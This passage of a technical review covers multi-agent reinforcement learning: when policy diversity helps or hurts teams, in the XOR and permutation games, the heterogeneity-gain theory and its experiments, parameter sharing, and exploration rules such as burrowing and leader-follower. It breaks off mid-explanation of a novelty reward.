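Fu, Yu and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Some Common Practices in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, analyse the XOR game. Two agents each pick one of two actions, and the team earns 1 if they pick differently and 0 if they pick the same. The game lasts one step and there is nothing to observe. Agents that share a policy therefore pick the first action with the same probability α, and their choices differ with probability

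2α(1 − α) ≤ 1/2.

When two agents must pick different actions to win, agents that share a policy can at best choose at random and win half the time, however long they train. Agents with separate policies can win every time, because one can always pick the first action and the other the second.

The permutation game extends this to *n* agents with *n* actions each, and gives a reward only if all the agents pick different actions. With four agents, 24 of the 256 joint actions earn the reward. A shared policy does best by choosing uniformly at random, which earns the reward about 9% of the time. Four robots would be playing this game if each had time for only one corridor and they earned a reward only for a full set of food.

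A harsher example comes from Kuba, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Trust Region Policy Optimisation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. An even number *n* of agents each choose 0 or 1. The team earns 1 if the first half of the agents all choose 0 and the second half all choose 1, or the other way round, and nothing otherwise. If every agent chooses 0 with probability θ, the expected reward is

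*J*(θ) = 2θ^(*n*/2) (1 − θ)^(*n*/2).

A shared policy's reward is highest at θ = 1/2, where it equals 2/2ⁿ. Separate policies can earn 1, so the best shared policy earns half of the optimum with two agents, an eighth with four and 1/512 with ten.

If both teams in this game start training by choosing at random, each team of ten agents succeeds once in 512 tries on average, whether or not its agents share a policy. After the first success, agents with separate policies can each become more likely to repeat what they just did. In the shared network, five agents' updates move the policy towards 0 and the other five move it towards 1, so at θ = 1/2 they cancel. The teams' final rewards therefore differ greatly, even though diversity did not help the agents find the solution sooner.

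### Which rewards call for different behaviour

Amir and colleagues study when, in general, a reward creates such a gap. In their model, each of *N* agents divides a total effort of 1 among *M* tasks. The effort matrix *A* has one row per agent and one column per task, and its entry *r*ᵢⱼ is the effort that agent *i* puts into task *j*. Effort can stand for anything the designer counts as a contribution, such as how close a robot is to a goal.

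Two functions turn the matrix into a reward. The inner aggregator *T* takes one column, meaning everyone's effort on one task, and produces a score for that task. The outer aggregator *U* combines the task scores into the team's reward:

*R*(*A*) = *U*(*T*(*a*₁), …, *T*(*a*_M)),

where *a*ⱼ is the column for task *j*. Both functions treat the agents and the tasks as interchangeable, and extra effort never lowers the reward. In a homogeneous team all the rows of the matrix are the same, and the heterogeneity gain is how much more the best matrix earns without that restriction.

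Suppose two agents each divide one unit of effort between two tasks. The inner aggregator is the maximum, so a task's score is the larger of the two agents' efforts on it. The outer aggregator is the mean of the two scores. If the agents are identical, both put *c* into the first task and 1 − *c* into the second, so the scores are *c* and 1 − *c*, and their mean is 1/2 for any *c*. If each agent instead puts all its effort into a different task, both scores are 1 and so is their mean. The gain is 1 − 1/2 = 1/2.

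If a minimum replaces the inner maximum, each task's score is the lowest effort any agent puts into it. Neither score can then exceed agent 1's effort on that task. Agent 1 has only 1 unit of effort to divide between the tasks, so the two scores add up to at most 1 and their mean is at most 1/2. Identical agents already reach 1/2, so the gain is 0.

The general rule depends on how evening out the agents' efforts changes the value of the function that combines them. Suppose one agent puts 0.9 into a task and another puts in 0.1, and they change this to 0.5 each. The maximum falls from 0.9 to 0.5, the minimum rises from 0.1 to 0.5, and the mean stays the same. A function is Schur-convex if evening out never raises its value, and Schur-concave if evening out never lowers it. The maximum is Schur-convex, the minimum is Schur-concave, and the mean is both because evening out doesn't change it.

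Amir and colleagues prove two main results:

- If the inner aggregator is Schur-concave, the heterogeneity gain is zero.
- If the inner aggregator is strictly Schur-convex and the reward rises whenever any task score rises, the gain is positive, except possibly when every best homogeneous plan puts all the agents' effort into a single task.

The proof of the first result takes any plan and replaces each agent's effort on a task with the team's average effort on it. Every agent now divides its effort in the same way, and no task score has fallen, so some homogeneous team does at least as well as any diverse one. The second proof instead concentrates the effort on each task in fewer agents while keeping the task's total effort the same, which raises the scores.

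The second result has an exception because a team can sometimes earn the maximum reward with every agent on the same task. For example, if the reward is the single highest effort on any task, identical agents who all do the first task earn the maximum of 1.

A **splitting task** gives reward when agents do different things, such as visiting different places, and an inner maximum describes it well. A **matching task** gives reward only when agents do the same thing, or meet in the same place, at the same time. Opening the crate that needs four robots is a matching task, and with four robots its gain is zero. Many tasks mix the two. If there are two crates and each needs two robots, a diverse team can split into two matching pairs and open both at once, while four robots that always stay together open one at a time. Amir and colleagues derive a positive gain for this kind of case in level-based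 foraging, a standard test in which agents on a grid collect items that need a minimum combined skill.

The benefit of diversity also depends on whether an agent can divide its effort. Suppose two agents, each with one unit of effort, work on two tasks. Each task's score is the team's mean effort on it, and the reward is the lower of the two scores. If agents can split their effort evenly, two identical agents earn 1/2, the same as a team with one agent on each task, so diversity adds nothing. If each agent must pick a single task, identical agents pick the same one and the other scores 0, so diversity raises the reward from 0 to 1/2.

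The XOR game is the case with two indivisible agents, an inner maximum and an outer minimum. Amir and colleagues calculate its gain as 1, because agents that make the same choice earn 0. Fu and colleagues would calculate it as 1/2, because agents that share a policy can still choose at random, and so differ half the time. Both calculations are correct, but they use different definitions of a homogeneous team.

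### What happened when the teams had to learn

The theory assumes that every team finds its best plan. To see what learning teams do, Amir and colleagues trained teams with separate policies and teams with one shared policy, and measured the difference in reward. They used three main settings:

- **Matrix game:** four agents choose once how to divide their effort among four tasks.
- **Multi-goal-capture:** two agents move towards two goals, and relative closeness to a goal counts as effort on it.
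- **Tag:** two chasers pursue two scripted escapees among obstacles. Effort is 1 once a chaser has caught a given escapee and 0 before, so the reward is sparse.

The table gives the average gain over nine seeds. The three columns use different reward scales.

| Outer, inner aggregator | What earns the reward | Matrix game | Multi-goal-capture | Tag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| min, max | Every task has an agent on it | 0.69 | 0.21 | 3.47 |
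| mean, max | As many tasks as possible have an agent | 0.72 | 0.12 | 0.36 |
| min, mean | Every task gets some of the team's effort | 0.00 | 0.01 | 1.68 |
| max, max | Any agent does any task | 0.03 | 0.00 | −0.30 |
| max, min | All the agents do the same task | −0.04 | −0.08 | −0.02 |

The pattern fits the theory well. In the matrix game, the calculated gain is 0.75 for the first two rows and 0 for the rest. The third row is positive only in Tag, where effort is all or nothing. The weakest result is the 0.36 in Tag, which had a standard deviation of 1.44 across seeds.

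A simulated football drill gave similar results, although only part of its reward had this form. Two agents had to deal with both the ball and a scripted defender, and they also earned a reward for moving the ball towards the goal and keeping the defender away from it. The gain was 1.76 when the added reward required one agent on each job and 1.18 when it used an outer mean. Two control versions, where the calculated gain was zero, gave 0.01 and −0.08.

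These measured gains compare trained teams, so they include differences in learning as well as in the best possible reward. For example, the first two rows have the same calculated gain in Multi-goal-capture, but the measured gains are 0.21 and 0.12. Amir and colleagues explain that with an outer minimum, identical agents have only one best behaviour, steering to the midpoint between the goals. Teams with a shared policy seldom found it. With an outer mean, many shared behaviours are equally good, so those teams did better. Part of the larger gain therefore comes from the shared-policy teams' failure to find the best homogeneous policy.

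The negative numbers matter more for the claim about rare rewards. In a matrix game with eight agents, eight tasks and indivisible effort, the team earned 1 only if all eight agents chose the same task. Agents choosing at random do this about once in 2.1 million tries, and training lasted 12 million steps. The calculated gain from diversity is zero, but teams with separate policies ended an average of 0.75 behind teams with a shared policy. A shared policy makes the solution easier to find because any preference it develops for one task applies to all eight agents. Amir and colleagues report that longer training closes the gap, so the separate policies could represent the solution but were slower to learn it.

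Tag supports the same conclusion when any catch by any chaser earns the reward. Teams with separate policies ended 0.30 behind with two chasers and 3.7 behind with eight chasers and three escapees, though the second figure varied a lot between seeds. Because the reward here is sparse and diversity does not raise the best possible reward, the worse results of teams that were free to differ are evidence against a general version of the claim. The evidence is limited because nobody recorded when each team made its first catch, and agents with separate networks don't necessarily behave very differently.

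Amir and colleagues also built Heterogeneity Gain Parameter Search (HetGPS), which looks for environments that favour diversity. It trains one team with separate policies and another with a shared policy in the same simulated environment, and measures the difference in their rewards. It then computes how small changes to the environment's settings would affect that difference, and adjusts them to increase it. This only works if gradients can be computed through the simulator. In Multi-goal-capture, the adjustable settings controlled the curvature of the two aggregators. Starting from plain averages or sums, HetGPS moved towards a Schur-convex inner aggregator and a Schur-concave outer one, which matches the theory, and it reached this combination even when it started from the opposite one. However, because HetGPS increases the difference between trained teams, it could also favour an environment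 in which the shared policy merely learns slowly. It can also be run in reverse to look for environments where a shared policy is enough.

### How a shared policy can get round the limit

A shared policy fails in the XOR game because both agents give it the same input, so anything that makes their inputs differ can remove this limit. Amir and colleagues showed this in Multi-goal-capture by giving agents a sensor for nearby teammates. As the sensor's range increased, the gain from diversity shrank, because agents with a shared policy could sense each other and head for different goals.

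The simplest fix is to include an agent index in the shared network's input. Terry, Grammel and colleagues (2020) prove in *Parameter Sharing For Heterogeneous Agents in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that a fully shared network with this index can converge to optimal policies. In the XOR game, the network only has to learn that agent 1 picks the first action and agent 2 picks the second.

Fu and colleagues compared shared and separate policies in a game where two agents start at opposite ends of a bridge that only one can cross at a time. Each agent loses reward in proportion to its distance from the far side. The best possible score was −0.48. A plain shared policy reached −0.64, while a shared policy that was given each agent's index reached −0.48 in all three seeds, as did a pair of separate policies. Adding the index was therefore enough to reach the best score without separate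 networks.

A shared policy with an index can even work better than separate networks. In a StarCraft battle of five units against six, Fu and colleagues measured median win rates of 35% for a plain shared policy, 89% for one with an index and 44% for separate networks. The separate networks could have represented whatever the indexed network did, so they scored lower because they learned less well.

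Physical differences can serve the same purpose as a label, as they did for the robots carrying a bar with an off-centre weight. Bettini and colleagues found the same with two robots of different mass, in a task where the heavy one should stay still to save energy. But when they added noise to the observations, the heavy robot sometimes started to move.

Memory also helps, because two agents that run the same policy can have different histories. Suppose the agents play the XOR game 100 times in a row and see after each round whether they won. Both can choose actions by coin flip until they win, and then each can keep repeating its winning action. On average they lose once before their first win and never lose after it, so they win about 99 rounds. At the crossing, memory would let each robot pick a corridor and stick to it, but the robots couldn't tell which corridors their teammates had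 chosen.

An agent whose policy has no memory can switch roles partway through a task. Bettini and colleagues put two real robots in the narrow corridor where one has to let the other pass. The shared policy completed all ten runs in simulation, but with the real robots it completed only five within a minute. It used the robots' speeds to determine which one should give way, and noisy speed estimates made them keep swapping roles. Separate policies did as well on the real robots as in simulation.

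Agents can also create differences between themselves during the task. In *Randomness is sometimes necessary for coordination*, Patil, Malegaonkar and Christensen (2026) had every agent draw a random number at each step and broadcast it to the team. The agents were ranked by their numbers, and each agent's network ignored teammates ranked below it. Agents using this method with one shared network won every XOR game. Ordinary shared policies won half the time when they drew their actions at random, and never when they took their most likely action. In a food-collecting task, however, a version without the ranking did just as well, because food reappeared in random places and the agents already saw different things.

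### What a test of discovery needs

The heterogeneity gain does not measure speed, so testing whether diversity helps agents discover a solution requires either a task where the gain is zero or a shared policy with enough information to express the solution, like the indexed policy in Pac-Men.

The reward formula alone can't guarantee that the gain is zero, because the gain can also depend on how the environment responds to actions. Amir and colleagues leave this effect open. Mieczkowski, Mon-Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Multi-Agent Specialization via Task Parallelizability*, argue that specialists do better than generalists when the environment limits how much work agents can do in parallel. They support this with experiments in Overcooked-AI, a simulated kitchen. Two cooks who get in each other's way at the only stove may need different jobs even if the reward is just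 the number of meals.

The learning algorithm can also limit what a team can learn. Some methods learn separate action values for each agent and rely on the assumption that the team does best when every agent takes its highest-valued action. Fu and colleagues prove that these methods cannot represent the payoffs of the XOR game, whether or not the agents share a network. A comparison between teams should therefore use the same algorithm for both, and that algorithm should be able to represent the solution.

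A team that can represent the solution may still never find it. The method of Patil and colleagues solved the permutation game with two and three agents, but training failed with five, even though random choices succeed about once in 26 tries. With ten agents, random choices succeed only about once in 2,756 tries. *Learning Progress Driven Multi-Agent Curriculum* (2022) reports that a standard algorithm learned no valid strategy for the ten-agent game unless the agents first trained on a suitable sequence of preparatory tasks.

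The ten-agent game, in which rewards are rare, would test discovery well if it included an agent index. A shared network and ten separate ones could then both represent a perfect solution, so any difference between the teams would have to come from how they search and learn.

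## How could diverse agents find a solution sooner?

Agents with different policies may find a solution sooner than agents that share one policy, even when the shared policy could also carry it out. They might repeat less of each other's search, each travel further, avoid settling into the same poor habit, or have fewer policies to search through. These explanations lead to different predictions about training, and one of them, travelling further, would also help a lone agent.

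### Less duplicated search

Suppose each of the four robots at the crossing has time to explore one of four corridors per episode, and the only food is at the end of one corridor, but no robot knows which. Robots that pick at random cover 4 × (1 − (3/4)⁴) ≈ 2.73 corridors on average, and cover all four in only 24 of 256 cases. If each robot is assigned a different corridor, the team always covers all four. The random team finds the food in 68% of episodes and needs 1.46 episodes on average to find it, while the assigned team needs one.

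This saving can't get much bigger. With as many robots as corridors, a random team covers at least 63% of them on average, so an assigned team is never more than 1.58 times as fast. With four robots and 100 corridors, random picks cover an average of 3.94 corridors, so there is almost no duplication to remove. Fixed assignments would do harm there, because the team would never search the other 96 corridors.

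Agents duplicate much more of each other's work when they make the same choices. Four robots that share a policy and always take its most likely action all search the same corridor, so assigning each a different corridor makes them four times as effective. The benefit of diversity therefore depends on how random the shared policy was.

De Paola, Zamboni and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Diversity in Parallel Agents*, give a formula that measures the overlap. Their agents explore separate copies of the same world and pool their data. Entropy, written *H*, measures how evenly visits are spread over places. If *d*ᵢ is the distribution of agent *i*'s visits and *d* is the distribution of the whole team's visits, then

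*H*(*d*) = average of *H*(*d*ᵢ) + average of KL(*d*ᵢ ‖ *d*).

The first term measures how widely each agent explores. The second uses KL divergence to measure how much the agents differ in the places they visit. It is zero when all the agents visit the same places equally often, and reaches its maximum of log *m* when no two of the *m* agents visit the same place.

The formula also shows that a team can explore widely without diversity. If each robot visits all four corridors equally often, the team's choice of corridor has an entropy of log₂ 4 = 2 bits, all from the first term. The entropy is also 2 bits if each robot keeps to its own corridor, but then it all comes from the second term. The two teams differ only in the short run. In a single episode where each robot visits one corridor, the entropy of the team's visits is always 2 bits if the robots have their own corridors, but averages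 1.32 bits if they choose at random.

De Paola and colleagues argue more generally that specialised agents need fewer samples to cover the space well, because each samples from a narrower distribution. But their proof only gives a sufficient number of samples, so it doesn't show that identical agents need more.

Mathematicians have studied a related question with random walkers, which move to a random neighbouring place at every step. Alon, Avin and colleagues (2007), in *Many Random Walks Are Faster Than One*, compared how long one walker and *k* independent walkers take to visit every place in a network. On a grid, *k* walkers are about *k* times as fast as one, as long as *k* is small compared with the size of the grid. On a ring, walkers that start together mostly visit the same places, so the speed-up grows only with log *k*, and doubling it requires roughly squaring the number of walkers.

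*Covering a graph with independent walks* (2021) gives a general condition for how much faster *k* walkers cover a graph than one when they start at random places. The speed-up is proportional to *k* as long as *k* is no larger than the cover time divided by the mixing time. The cover time is how long one walker takes to visit everywhere, and the mixing time is how long it takes until its position barely depends on where it started. Long corridors are more like a ring than a grid in this respect, so robots wandering in them would repeat much of each other's search.

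But agents don't need distinct policies to avoid this. Feinerman, Korman and colleagues (2012), in *Collaborative Search on the Plane without Communication*, studied *k* identical agents that start at one point and look for a target at an unknown distance *D*. The agents can't communicate, and each makes its own random choices. No team can do better than a time of order

*D* + *D*²/*k*,

because some agent has to walk the distance *D*, and there are about *D*² places within that distance to divide among *k* agents. Feinerman and colleagues prove that identical agents can match this limit, up to a constant factor, if they know roughly how many of them there are. If they don't know, the search takes longer by a factor that grows slightly faster than log *k*.

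Distinct policies could therefore improve on the best identical searchers by at most a constant factor. The identical searchers need some memory, since they pick a random direction, walk straight for a set distance, search in a spiral and return. The robots in Pac-Men have no memory, so they couldn't use this method.

If diverse teams succeed because their agents duplicate less of each other's exploration, those agents should visit fewer of the same places before the first reward than agents in a shared-policy team do. Each agent on its own should explore no better than an agent from the shared-policy team.

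### Commitment

A robot that picks a new random direction at every step needs about *L*² steps to travel a distance *L*, while a robot that drifts steadily in one direction needs about *L*. Suppose the shortest corridor at the crossing is 10 cells long, so the north corridor is 30. A lone robot that moves to a random neighbouring cell at each step takes 3,900 steps on average to reach the north end, because it keeps turning back and wandering into the other corridors. Walking straight there takes 30 steps, and an episode lasts 300.

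Even a slight drift makes a difference over long distances. If a robot's moves have mean μ and standard deviation σ, then after *t* steps drift has moved it μ*t* cells and noise has moved it about σ√*t*. With μ = 0.1 and σ = 1, the two are equal after 100 steps. After 300 steps, drift has moved the robot 30 cells and noise about 17.

In Pac-Men, DiCo's minimum SND makes the robots both commit to corridors and behave differently from each other. The robots have no memory, so they can commit to different corridors only if their policies differ. If they had memory, four identical robots could each pick a random direction and keep to it.

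Dimakopoulou and Van Roy (2018), in *Coordinated Exploration in Concurrent Reinforcement Learning*, treat commitment as a separate requirement. They study agents that learn in parallel, share every observation immediately and don't get in each other's way. Such agents, they argue, need three properties to explore efficiently:

- **Adaptivity:** they use new information as it arrives.
- **Commitment:** they carry through plans that take many steps.
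- **Diversity:** they divide up the things there are to learn.

One of their experiments shows commitment working without diversity. Agents start in the middle of a line of 100 places. The last step at one end gives a reward of 100 and the last step at the other gives −100, but the agents don't know which end is which. Once any agent reaches either end, they all find out. Some agents redrew their guess about the world at every step, so they went back and forth and rarely reached an end. Adding more of these agents didn't help. Other agents followed an optimistic rule that sent them all to the right. They did well despite having no diversity, because reaching one end also reveals what is at the other.

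In another experiment, each agent chooses one of ten chains and can't switch afterwards. The environment therefore enforces commitment, which isolates the effect of diversity. Agents learn a chain's value only at its end. Under the optimistic rule, every agent chose the chain with the most uncertain value, and agents started on the next chain only after enough others had reached the end of the current one. It took 100,000 of these agents to match the average result of 100 agents that chose using their own random guesses. This factor of 1,000 is far above the 1.58 calculated earlier because it compares agents that all choose alike with agents that choose at random, without being assigned to particular chains.

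In a third experiment, agents looked for the best ten-step route through random networks of 100 places. Dimakopoulou and Van Roy measured regret, the reward lost compared with acting perfectly. The best methods had all three properties. Regret was 49.9% higher for the method that lacked diversity and 191% higher for the one that lacked commitment. These methods also differ in other ways, so the numbers show only roughly how much each property matters.

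The best methods use what Dimakopoulou and Van Roy call seed sampling. Each agent draws a set of random numbers, called a seed, at the start and keeps it. All the agents follow the same rule, but their different seeds lead them to different guesses about the world. Keeping the seeds fixed stops those guesses from changing for no reason. *Scalable Coordinated Exploration in Concurrent Reinforcement Learning* (2018) tested this on cartpole, a standard task in which an agent balances a pole on a moving cart. As the number of parallel agents grew, seed sampling improved quickly, while three methods that each lacked one of the properties improved much more slowly or not at all.

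If commitment explains the benefit in Pac-Men, robots from diverse teams should go further before turning back, and a lone robot with an equally strong, steady push should reach distant food sooner than one that wanders.

### Escape from a shared habit

Teams often find an easy reward first, and learning from it can make them less likely to find a harder one. Suppose the four robots at the crossing share a policy, and after they learn from the nearby food, it chooses south 97% of the time and each other corridor 1% of the time. At least one robot then goes north in only 3.9% of episodes, down from 68% when they all chose at random. If one robot has its own policy and still chooses at random, at least one goes north in 27% of episodes.

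In simulated football, Bettini and colleagues found that homogeneous teams most often learned to have every player chase the ball, while teams with controlled diversity learned to pass. In one example, a player ran straight to the opponents' goal while its teammate took the ball past a defender in the corner and passed it across. In two-against-two matches without kicking, teams did best at a diversity level (SND) of 0.2, while 0.1 was too little and 0.5 too much. The players also had a dense reward, so these results are evidence that diversity helps teams avoid poor strategies, but not that it helps when rewards are rare.

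A simplified version of Tag shows why such habits are hard to break. Suppose the chasers can trap the evader only if one of them takes a detour for five steps in a row while the other chases directly. The chance of this in one attempt depends on how often each chaser chooses the detour at each step:

| Chaser 1 | Chaser 2 | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 1 in 85,000 |
| 50% | 50% | 1 in 512 |
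| 90% | 10% | 35% |

The first row is a shared habit of chasing. Giving the chasers separate networks doesn't change the odds of finding a solution if both networks learn the same habit. This fits Bettini and colleagues' result for Tag, where chasers that were free to differ still both ran straight at the evader. A high enough diversity target stops them from both doing this, but it doesn't determine what they do instead. One chaser might take the detour or circle uselessly in a corner.

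More randomness also helps, even if the chasers share a policy. In the second row, it makes success 166 times as likely as under the shared habit, though still far less likely than with the right division of roles.

If this mechanism is at work, a team's reward should level off while its agents behave alike, and rise again soon after something forces them to behave differently. Diversity should have little effect on how soon the team finds the first, easy reward.

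### Fewer policies to search

Bettini and colleagues also argue that keeping a team's diversity at a set level "significantly" reduces the space of policies the team has to search. The example of the four robots shows how this could work. If each robot picks one corridor, there are 256 possible assignments. The table groups them by how many of the six pairs of robots are in different corridors.

| Assignment | Pairs that differ | Number of assignments |
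|---|---|---|
| All in different corridors | 6 | 24 |
| Two together, the others apart | 5 | 144 |
| Two and two | 4 | 36 |
| Three together, one apart | 3 | 48 |
| All together | 0 | 4 |

Suppose only one of the 256 assignments earns a reward, and it puts each robot in a different corridor. An assignment chosen at random has a 1 in 256 chance of being the right one. If the designer knows that the robots must all be in different corridors, only 24 assignments remain, so the chance rises to 1 in 24. If the rewarded assignment instead has exactly two robots sharing a corridor, knowing this helps much less, because 144 assignments remain.

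Having no diversity reduces the number of assignments the most. If all four robots must open a crate in the north, requiring them to stay together cuts the number from 256 to 4. Requiring them all to differ would make success impossible. The best level of diversity for this mechanism therefore depends on the task, and may be zero.

The counting argument is less convincing for neural networks. A network has thousands of adjustable numbers, and fixing the SND places only one condition on them. DiCo also adds a network for each agent to the shared one. Learning follows gradients instead of trying policies at random, so the size of the space doesn't directly determine how long the search takes. The argument is strongest when the target is close to the highest possible SND, as it was for the rowboat, because few combinations of actions then meet it.

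If a smaller search space explains the faster learning, teams should learn fastest at a certain level of diversity and more slowly above or below it. The rowboat results showed this pattern. Low diversity targets should also speed up learning in tasks that suit uniform behaviour, and less duplication could not explain that effect. The Reverse Transport results fit this prediction, although at very low diversity the robots also benefit from learning almost everything from each other's experience.

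### When diversity slows the search

Spreading out can be the wrong way to explore. In *Coordinated Exploration via Intrinsic Rewards for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Iqbal and Sha (2019) give the example of a world where travelling in a group is safer.

The cost is easy to calculate for a simple matching task. Two robots earn a reward only if both press a button in the same step. They press it independently, with probabilities *p*₁ and *p*₂, so they succeed with probability *p*₁*p*₂. If the average of the two probabilities is *p* and each differs from it by *d*, this is

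(*p* + *d*)(*p* − *d*) = *p*² − *d*².

For a given average pressing rate, the robots are most likely to succeed when they are identical. If two robots each press 10% of the time, they succeed about once in 100 tries. If one presses 19% of the time and the other 1%, they succeed about once in 526 tries. Differences between robots reduce the chance of success by a larger factor when there are more robots. Four robots that each press 10% of the time all press together about once in 10,000 tries, but if two press 19% of the time and two press 1%, they do so about once in 277,000.

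In the corresponding splitting task, the robots earn a reward if exactly one of them presses. The probability is

*p*₁(1 − *p*₂) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₁) = 2*p*(1 − *p*) + 2*d*².

In the XOR game, agents with different policies can win every time, whereas agents that share a policy without an index win at most half the time.

However, the gain is small when the action is rare. If two identical robots each take the action 10% of the time, they succeed 18% of the time, and no difference between them can raise this above 20% while the average stays at 10%. The same kind of difference can make a matching task five times slower or prevent success. So with only two robots and a rare action, diversity can hurt much more than it can help. It can help more when many agents must all do different things, as in the ten-agent permutation game.

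These calculations hold the average probability fixed, but a method that makes agents differ may also make them more active. If one robot's probability rises from 10% to 19% and the other's stays at 10%, the chance of a match nearly doubles, from 1% to 1.9%. DiCo could have this effect, because a minimum SND can force robots to push harder.

They also assume that the robots' probabilities stay constant, whereas policies change during training. Suppose two robots share a policy, and each presses 19% of the time in half of training and 1% in the other half. Both always have the same probability, so the average chance of a match is (0.19² + 0.01²)/2 = 0.018. If they have separate policies that vary just as much but independently, the average is only 0.01. Sharing a policy therefore helps agents find a match even when its probabilities change at random. This may partly explain why separate policies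 fell behind in the eight-agent matching game of Amir and colleagues.

In real tasks, agents can often also wait for each other. If a robot that reaches the button can hold it down, two robots that each have a 10% chance of reaching it per step need 15 steps on average, instead of 100 without waiting. Robots with chances of 19% and 1% need 100 steps instead of 526. Waiting helps both teams, but the identical robots are still much faster.

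Agents may also need to act differently to meet in one place. Two robots at opposite ends of a corridor have to move in opposite directions to meet in the middle. If they can see which end they are at, both can use the same policy to move towards the middle, so the team can have an SND of 0 even though the robots move differently.

When agents need to act differently, separate policies help only if they become different in a useful way. *Heterogeneous-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes a game in which two agents each choose 0 or 1. The team earns 2 if they choose differently, 0 if both choose 0, and −1 if both choose 1. When both agents choose 0 more than 60% of the time, each would do better by switching to 1 if the other didn't. If both switch at once, they earn −1. The agents have separate policies, but they still fail to choose differently because they respond to the same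 situation in the same way.

Smaller and noisier updates can avoid this. Fu and colleagues prove that separate policies can learn a perfect solution to the XOR game by stochastic policy gradient, which adjusts each policy gradually using randomly sampled actions. Chance differences between the agents can then grow until each agent settles on a different action.

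## Should agents explore apart or together?

If differences between agents help on splitting tasks and hurt on matching tasks, the best way for a team to explore should depend on the task. Researchers can test this by giving agents an intrinsic reward for novelty and varying how much the reward depends on what teammates have already seen. Iqbal and Sha ran an early experiment like this, using the same set of rules on tasks that call for opposite behaviour.

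### Five ways to share novelty

Each agent counts how often it has visited every cell of a grid. A cell that it has visited *N* times has a novelty of 1/*N*^0.7 for that agent. Suppose agent 1 has visited a cell 100 times and agent 2 has visited it once. The cell's novelty is about 0.04 for agent 1 and 1 for agent 2, and the average is 0.52. Iqbal and Sha compared five rules for turning these numbers into rewards:

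- *Independent*: each agent earns the cell's novelty to itself. Agent 2 earns 1 for going there, whatever agent 1 has done.
- *Minimum*: each agent earns the lowest novelty that the cell has for anyone. Both earn 0.04, so agents gain most by going where nobody has been.
- *Covering*: an agent earns a reward only if the cell is more novel to it than to the average agent. Here only agent 2 does, so agents keep moving to places that their teammates know better.
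- *Burrowing*: an agent earns a reward only if the cell is less novel to it than to the average agent. Here only agent 1 does. This sounds backwards, but it makes an agent push on into the region where it started until it reaches a dead end.
- *Leader-follower*: the first agent burrows and the others cover, so they follow it around.

The agents start in a central room and look for treasures. In the first task, the team has to collect every treasure, and any agent can pick up any of them. In the second, all the agents have to collect the same treasure. In the third, each agent has its own assigned treasure. The whole team receives a reward for each valid pick-up and a small penalty for each step. Iqbal and Sha also built versions of the tasks in VizDoom, a 3D maze where agents see only what is in front of them.

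The table shows how many treasures two agents found on average over six runs. The maximum is 2.

| Task | Independent | Minimum | Covering | Burrowing | Leader-follower | Learned selector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, share out | 0.14 | 1.62 | 0.13 | 1.98 | 0.18 | 2.00 |
| Grid, same treasure | 2.00 | 0.92 | 1.11 | 0.98 | 1.73 | 1.83 |
| Grid, assigned | 1.39 | 0.67 | 0.29 | 0.67 | 0.83 | 2.00 |
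| VizDoom, share out | 0.94 | 1.57 | 0.16 | 1.94 | 0.61 | 1.98 |
| VizDoom, same treasure | 1.52 | 1.53 | 0.70 | 0.63 | 1.93 | 1.23 |
| VizDoom, assigned | 0.18 | 0.64 | 0.45 | 0.29 | 0.20 | 1.64 |

Among the five fixed rules, burrowing worked best when the agents could divide the treasures among themselves but poorly when they all had to collect the same one. Leader-follower showed the opposite pattern. With three agents on the grid, leader-follower teams got all three agents to the same treasure in every run, while burrowing teams averaged 1.80.

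Spreading out under the minimum rule can hurt a team's performance. On the grid, when all agents had to collect the same treasure, teams of two, three and four scored 0.92, 1.11 and 0.93, about what a team earns when one agent finds the treasure and no others join it. Iqbal and Sha explain that once one agent has explored the area around a reward, this rule gives the others no reason to go there.

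The grid results are confounded, though, by wormholes that send agents back to the start. The chance of one opening grows ten times as fast in the first task as in the other two, which may partly explain why independent exploration scored 0.14 in the first task and 2.00 in the second. The VizDoom results are better evidence that the best rule depends on the task, since the order of burrowing and leader-follower also reverses between tasks there.

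Duplicated search can't fully explain the 0.14 either. If two agents kept going to the same treasure, they would score about 1. At 0.14, neither agent reached any treasure in at least 86% of episodes. Burrowing makes agents follow one route for a long time, so it may succeed as much because they stick to a route as because they are in different places. The covering rule also takes teammates into account, but its agents kept switching regions and found almost nothing in this task.

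### Learning which rule to use

Designers often don't know in advance whether agents should spread out in a given task, so Iqbal and Sha trained a selector that picks one exploration rule for the whole team at the start of each episode. The selector keeps a number for each rule and is more likely to pick rules with higher numbers. A rule's number rises when its policies earn more of the task's own reward, and a bonus for randomness keeps the selector from settling on one rule too early. Each agent has a separate set of output layers for each rule, and all these layers learn from all the recorded experience, so trying five rules takes no more experience than trying one.

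The selector matched or beat the best fixed rule in most settings. It did worse when three agents on the grid had to collect the same treasure (1.80 against 3.00), and in the VizDoom version of that task. Iqbal and Sha suspect that agents in these cases need to commit early to one way of exploring, and that trying every rule prevents this.

The selector did surprisingly well when each agent had an assigned treasure, a task that needs no coordination. In the two runs that Iqbal and Sha examined, it switched to burrowing when the agents solved the task. Burrowing alone often failed on this task, probably because an agent could commit to the wrong region and never recover. The selector could switch to burrowing after the agents' regions happened to match their treasures.

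Two control experiments help explain why it worked. In one, the selector chose among several sets of policies that all used independent novelty and differed only in their random starting weights. This did worse, so having several options was not enough. The other control measured novelty by how often the team had been in each combination of positions, and it learned more slowly. With 500 cells, two agents have 250,000 combinations, and nearly all stay novel for a long time.

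### When everyone has to meet

Collecting the same treasure is a fairly easy matching task because the first agent to arrive already earns something. Aydeniz and colleagues studied a harder one, in which five rovers have 50 steps to find a single distant point and must all observe it at the same time. The team earns 1 if it succeeds and 0 otherwise, and it learns the result only at the end of the episode.

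The baseline rewarded each rover for maximising the entropy of its own observations. A rover earned log(*d* + 1), where *d* is the distance from its current observation to one of the nearest observations it had already made in that episode. These teams failed, which Aydeniz and colleagues attribute to a lack of coordination. Their heat maps show the rovers clustering in the same regions and not spreading far enough to reach the point.

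The reward also discourages the rovers from meeting. A rover that arrives first earns little by waiting, since nothing around it is new any more. If each rover is near the point 20% of the time, independently of the others, all five are there together about 0.03% of the time.

Spare rovers make a meeting much easier. If ten rovers are each near the point 20% of the time, at least five of them are there together 3.3% of the time, about 100 times as often as with only five rovers. This may help explain why the entropy baseline did moderately well in an easier version of the task, which had two points and twice as many rovers as either point required.

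Aydeniz and colleagues propose a different reward, Counterfactual Conditional Likelihood (CCL), which compares what a rover sees now with what it saw one step earlier. The calculation has five steps:
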